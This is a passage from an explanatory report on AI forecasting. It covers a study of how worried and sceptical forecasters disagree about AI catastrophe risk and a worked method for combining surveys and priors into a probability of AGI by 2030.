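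The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the public and political response to AI that spring rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

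The participants' main task was to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants forecast the most promising ones. For each question, they gave the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers used these forecasts to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "no". The table gives medians, so the figures in a row don't always average back to the starting estimates.

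| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": worried, sceptics | Worried group's risk after "yes", "no" | Sceptics' risk after "yes", "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
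| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The METR question did the most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues expect its answer to shrink the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, or a little over one point. Most of that reduction would come from a "no", which would slightly reassure the worried participant. A "yes" would widen this pair's gap to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all.

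For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But it gives outsiders nothing to check, and the sceptics' median would not change if the safety researchers became less worried.

The question about compulsory testing shows most clearly why accuracy on near-term questions might not carry over to long-term ones. A "yes" would favour the worried group's forecasts by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics' by 4.5 to 1, so the answer will be good evidence about who understands AI policy. Yet neither group's median participant would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe because of it. One group could turn out to be much better at forecasting 2030 without giving the other grounds, by its own reasoning,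 to revise its view of 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has left open how far the 2030 results should change views of the longer-term risk.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to a result that would raise it to 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, has to equal their present one. The researchers also asked about each question separately. Several surprises in a row might change people's estimates much more than any single one, but only if each added new evidence.

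The project was about catastrophe, so its findings apply less directly to the arrival of transformative AI. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans in at least 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars.

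The two groups also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which is close to an economic definition of transformative AI. The worried group gave 43% and the sceptics 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every worried participant's. Nobody searched for early questions whose answers would change this forecast. The 4% growth question would be an obvious candidate, although it was useless for predicting catastrophe. Another would be how much work AI does unsupervised in ordinary firms once it has mastered the corresponding benchmark, because Lifland and Erdil would expect different results there.

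## From the forecasts to a probability for the next few years

Near-term results can't yet show whose date for transformative AI is right, so anyone who needs a probability now has to build it from forecasts that disagree. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Choose a milestone with a written definition, and a date.
2. Turn each source's forecast into a probability for that milestone by that date.
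3. Correct older forecasts for the years that have passed and for what people have learned since.
4. Weight the groups and combine their probabilities.
5. Repeat the calculation with other defensible choices and report the range.

This example calculates a probability of AGI by the end of 2030, four years from now, because several surveys asked about that year. It uses the definition of AGI from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is roughly commercially available AI that beats very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The results illustrate the method and are not recommended estimates.

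### What LEAP's dates imply

The calculation starts from the median LEAP expert's answers in spring 2026: an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The earliest of these dates is nine years after 2030, so estimating the probability by 2030 requires fitting a curve to these answers.

A common choice is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With t as the number of years since the survey,

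P(AGI within t years) = 0.8 × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The median wait, from the survey to the end of 2050, is 24.6 years, so μ = ln 24.6. The other two dates are 13.6 and 39.6 years away. They set the spread, σ = (ln 39.6 − ln 13.6)/1.349 = 0.79, because the quartiles of a standard bell curve are 1.349 apart. The end of 2030 was 4.6 years away. Φ is then 1.7%, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.4%.

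This curve falls slightly below the panel's answer for 2039, so it may also be too low for 2030. Fitting it only to the 2039 and 2050 dates raises the result to 2.3%. Other curves that fit the same answers give higher figures.

| Curve | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Lognormal, fitted to all three dates | 1.4% |
| Lognormal, fitted to 2039 and 2050 only | 2.3% |
| Gamma, the type AI Impacts uses | 3.6% |
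| Same yearly chance from the survey until 2039 | 7.4% |

The answers themselves allow anything from 0% to 20%, the panel's overall chance by 2039.

There is some evidence that forecasters see a lower yearly chance of AGI in the early years than in later ones. In the 2022 tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A constant yearly chance would imply a 7% chance by the end of 2030, but the superforecasters' answer for 2030 was 1%. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, however, gave early probabilities close to what a constant yearly chance would imply. LEAP's experts could resemble either group.

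The 1–2% may not match what any panellist believes, because nobody asked the panel for a probability by 2030. The figure combines medians from separate answers, and those medians would hardly change if a minority of panellists were confident that AGI would arrive by 2030. The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey are also for the panel's verdict, not for AGI itself. If panellists assumed the verdict would come two years after AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would equal the chance of a verdict by the end of 2032, which is about 5% on the curve fitted to the earlier dates.

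### What the same panel said about 2030

In February 2026, two months before giving those dates, LEAP members estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues report that the median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 15%.

The rapid scenario is in most respects harder to reach than LEAP's AGI. It requires robots that can help in any home or factory, and AI that does everything as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The 20% therefore conflicts with the 2% for AGI, and averaging can't explain the conflict, because both figures are based on medians.

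The question's "best match" wording probably explains much of the conflict, since AI could match the rapid scenario more closely than the other two without meeting all its conditions. People choosing between three scenarios may also be inclined to give each a sizeable share. The 20% is therefore too high as a probability that the whole scenario comes true, but it suggests that many panellists take very fast progress more seriously than their AGI dates imply.

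The result also depends on who answers. Karger and colleagues put the scenarios to a separate group of 121 experts, more than half of them economists, whose median for rapid progress was 10%. The different mix of professions doesn't fully account for the gap, because economists gave 20% in LEAP and 10% in the separate group. The separate group's survey began in October 2025, four months before LEAP's, so some of its respondents had seen less of the recent progress.

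### Other forecasts for 2030

The XPT's Bostrom question asked directly about 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports probabilities of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from experts. The milestone has no list of tasks or limit on cost. It depends on Bostrom's judgement, which could come before or after a system passes LEAP's test.

Some forecasters with good records gave much higher probabilities. In January 2023, three months after the tournament closed, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Its members had also done well on earlier questions, so relying on forecasters' track records could lead to a probability of either 1% or 31%.

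In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Their combined forecast reaches 20% in 2031, which implies about 18% by the end of 2030. They gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, which implies about 5% by the end of 2030 if the yearly chance is constant.

The highest figure comes from the people who forecast AI progress for AI Digest at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030, which implies that the median respondent put the chance of HLMI by then at about 50%.

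AI Digest had recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were people who already followed AI closely. Many were also alarmed by it, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The AI Futures Project notes that their benchmark record would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, but respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who gave earlier ones.

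Even the definition these respondents used is unclear. Epoch AI quotes the AI Impacts wording, which covers every task, and thinks the milestone includes robotics. The AI Futures Project describes the milestone as AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

Machines that met the AI Impacts definition of HLMI would also meet LEAP's definition of AGI once someone sold them. A consistent forecaster should therefore consider LEAP's AGI at least as likely as HLMI, allowing for the time it takes to bring a product to market. This would justify raising the HLMI figures. But respondents have paid so little attention to definitions that the size of the correction would be a guess, so this calculation leaves it out.

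### Correcting for age

An old forecast needs two corrections, which work in opposite directions. Some of its probability belonged to years that have now passed without AGI. If F(2026) and F(2030) are the probabilities by the end of those years, the chance that remains is

(F(2030) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026)).

The researchers' curve for HLMI reaches about 8% by the end of 2026, so the 18% for 2030 becomes (18 − 8)/(100 − 8), or 11%. The XPT and AI Digest figures have no published curve, so the calculation assumes a constant yearly chance for them. This removes too much probability for the early years if the forecasters expected most of it to fall in the later ones.

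The forecasters have also learned more since making their forecasts. The AI Impacts surveys give a rough idea of how much new information can change a forecast, because they asked about HLMI before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2022, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about seven years, or 1.5% a year. In 2023, they gave it a 10% chance within about four years, or 2.6% a year, which is about 1.75 times the earlier rate.

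The table rounds this up to 2 and doubles the odds for every forecast made before 2025. This rule is crude because it is based on the size of one revision by one group, and the researchers had already seen ChatGPT when they answered in 2023.

| Source and milestone | Date of forecast | By end of 2030, as given | After removing past years | After doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, AGI | October 2022 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
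| XPT experts, AGI | October 2022 | 9% | 4.5% | 9% |
| AI researchers, HLMI | October 2023 | 18% | 11% | 20% |
| AI researchers, full automation of labour | October 2023 | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| AI Digest respondents, HLMI | Early 2025 | 50% | 37% | Not applied |
| LEAP experts, AGI | Spring 2026 | 2% | 2% | Not applied |

For the XPT, the two corrections cancel out. Half of the period the forecasters considered has passed, and if the researchers' revision is a fair guide, the news since 2022 has been about twice as favourable to early AGI as the forecasters expected.

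LEAP's forecast may already need a correction too. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% reliability on eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. METR's figure had already reached 3.1 hours that May. Even at the slow pace implied by the panel's forecast for the end of 2026, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. People who expected this in 2030 presumably thought AGI was further away than they would think now. Doubling their odds would raise the 2% to about 4%.

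### An estimate without forecasters

A method that doesn't rely on asking people for dates provides a useful check on the forecasts. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone isolated from the world since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, who knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, a higher standard than LEAP's.

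In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with an unknown chance of success. Davidson chose a starting chance of 1 in 300 by looking at how often other ambitious research programmes had succeeded and how often technologies had transformed work and society. Each failure lowers the estimate a little. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

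m / (300 + n + m − 1).

With 65 failures by the end of 2020, this gives 4% for the 16 years to 2036. Other versions count a 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power of the largest AI system, as one attempt. Both were growing fast, so each year contained many attempts, which raised the central estimates to 8% and 15%, respectively. Davidson's weighted average of all the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave results from 1% to 18%.

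Extending the yearly version to the present gives 71 failures and a probability of 4/374, or about 1%, for 2027 to 2030. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives a probability of about 6% before 2030 for the combined version, counting from 2021. Spreading that 6% evenly over those years leaves 2–3% for the next four.

These figures are close to the 1–2% implied by LEAP's dates. That is surprising, because the panel knew what AI could do in 2026 and Davidson's isolated observer does not. Either the experts thought AI's abilities were little evidence about whether AGI would arrive in the next few years, or the lognormal curve gives early AGI less probability than they had in mind. The panel's answer on rapid progress makes the second explanation more likely.

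Epoch AI noted in 2022 that Davidson's near-term figures were too high because the method ignored how far existing systems were from AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the same omission could now make the figures too low. The result also depends on the starting chance, which is a judgement. With 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 300, the yearly version gives 2.3% for the next four years, and with 1 in 1,000 it gives 0.4%. The method is more useful for showing that one can reach an estimate of a few percent without special optimism than for choosing between 1% and 10%.

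### Four ways to weight the groups

The last step combines five inputs: 1% from the XPT superforecasters, 9% from the XPT experts, 2% from LEAP's experts, 13% from AI researchers (the average of HLMI and full automation) and 37% from AI Digest's respondents. AI Digest's respondents stand in for people who expect AGI soon, including many company insiders. Demis Hassabis's forecast of about 50% by 2030 would serve a similar purpose.

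The table uses the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which is appropriate when forecasters disagree about which theory of AI progress is right. Its columns use three figures for LEAP: the converted AGI dates, the same dates assuming a constant yearly chance, and the panel's answer about rapid progress.

| Weighting | LEAP at 2% | LEAP at 7% | LEAP at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts only | 2% | 7% | 20% |
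| Everyone except AI Digest, equally | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| All five, equally | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| Half to AI Digest, half shared by the others | 22% | 22% | 24% |

The results run from 2% to 24%, and all of them use published forecasts and a defensible rule. They depend most on the weight given to people who expect AGI soon. In the left-hand column, moving ten percentage points of weight from the other groups to AI Digest's respondents adds about three percentage points to the result. Someone who relies on LEAP alone doesn't have to choose weights, but does have to choose which of the panel's answers to use, and the answer on rapid progress gives a probability ten times as high as the converted dates do.

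The formula matters too. With equal weights and LEAP at 2%, the geometric mean of odds gives 7% instead of 12%.

Better survey data would change the result less. If every date LEAP's experts gave had been three years earlier, their converted figure would rise from about 2% to about 6%, but the equal-weight result would rise by less than one point. Using the researchers' median instead of their mean would roughly halve their 13% figure and lower the equal-weight result by about one point. Leaving out the correction for news would lower the equal-weight result from 12% to 10%.
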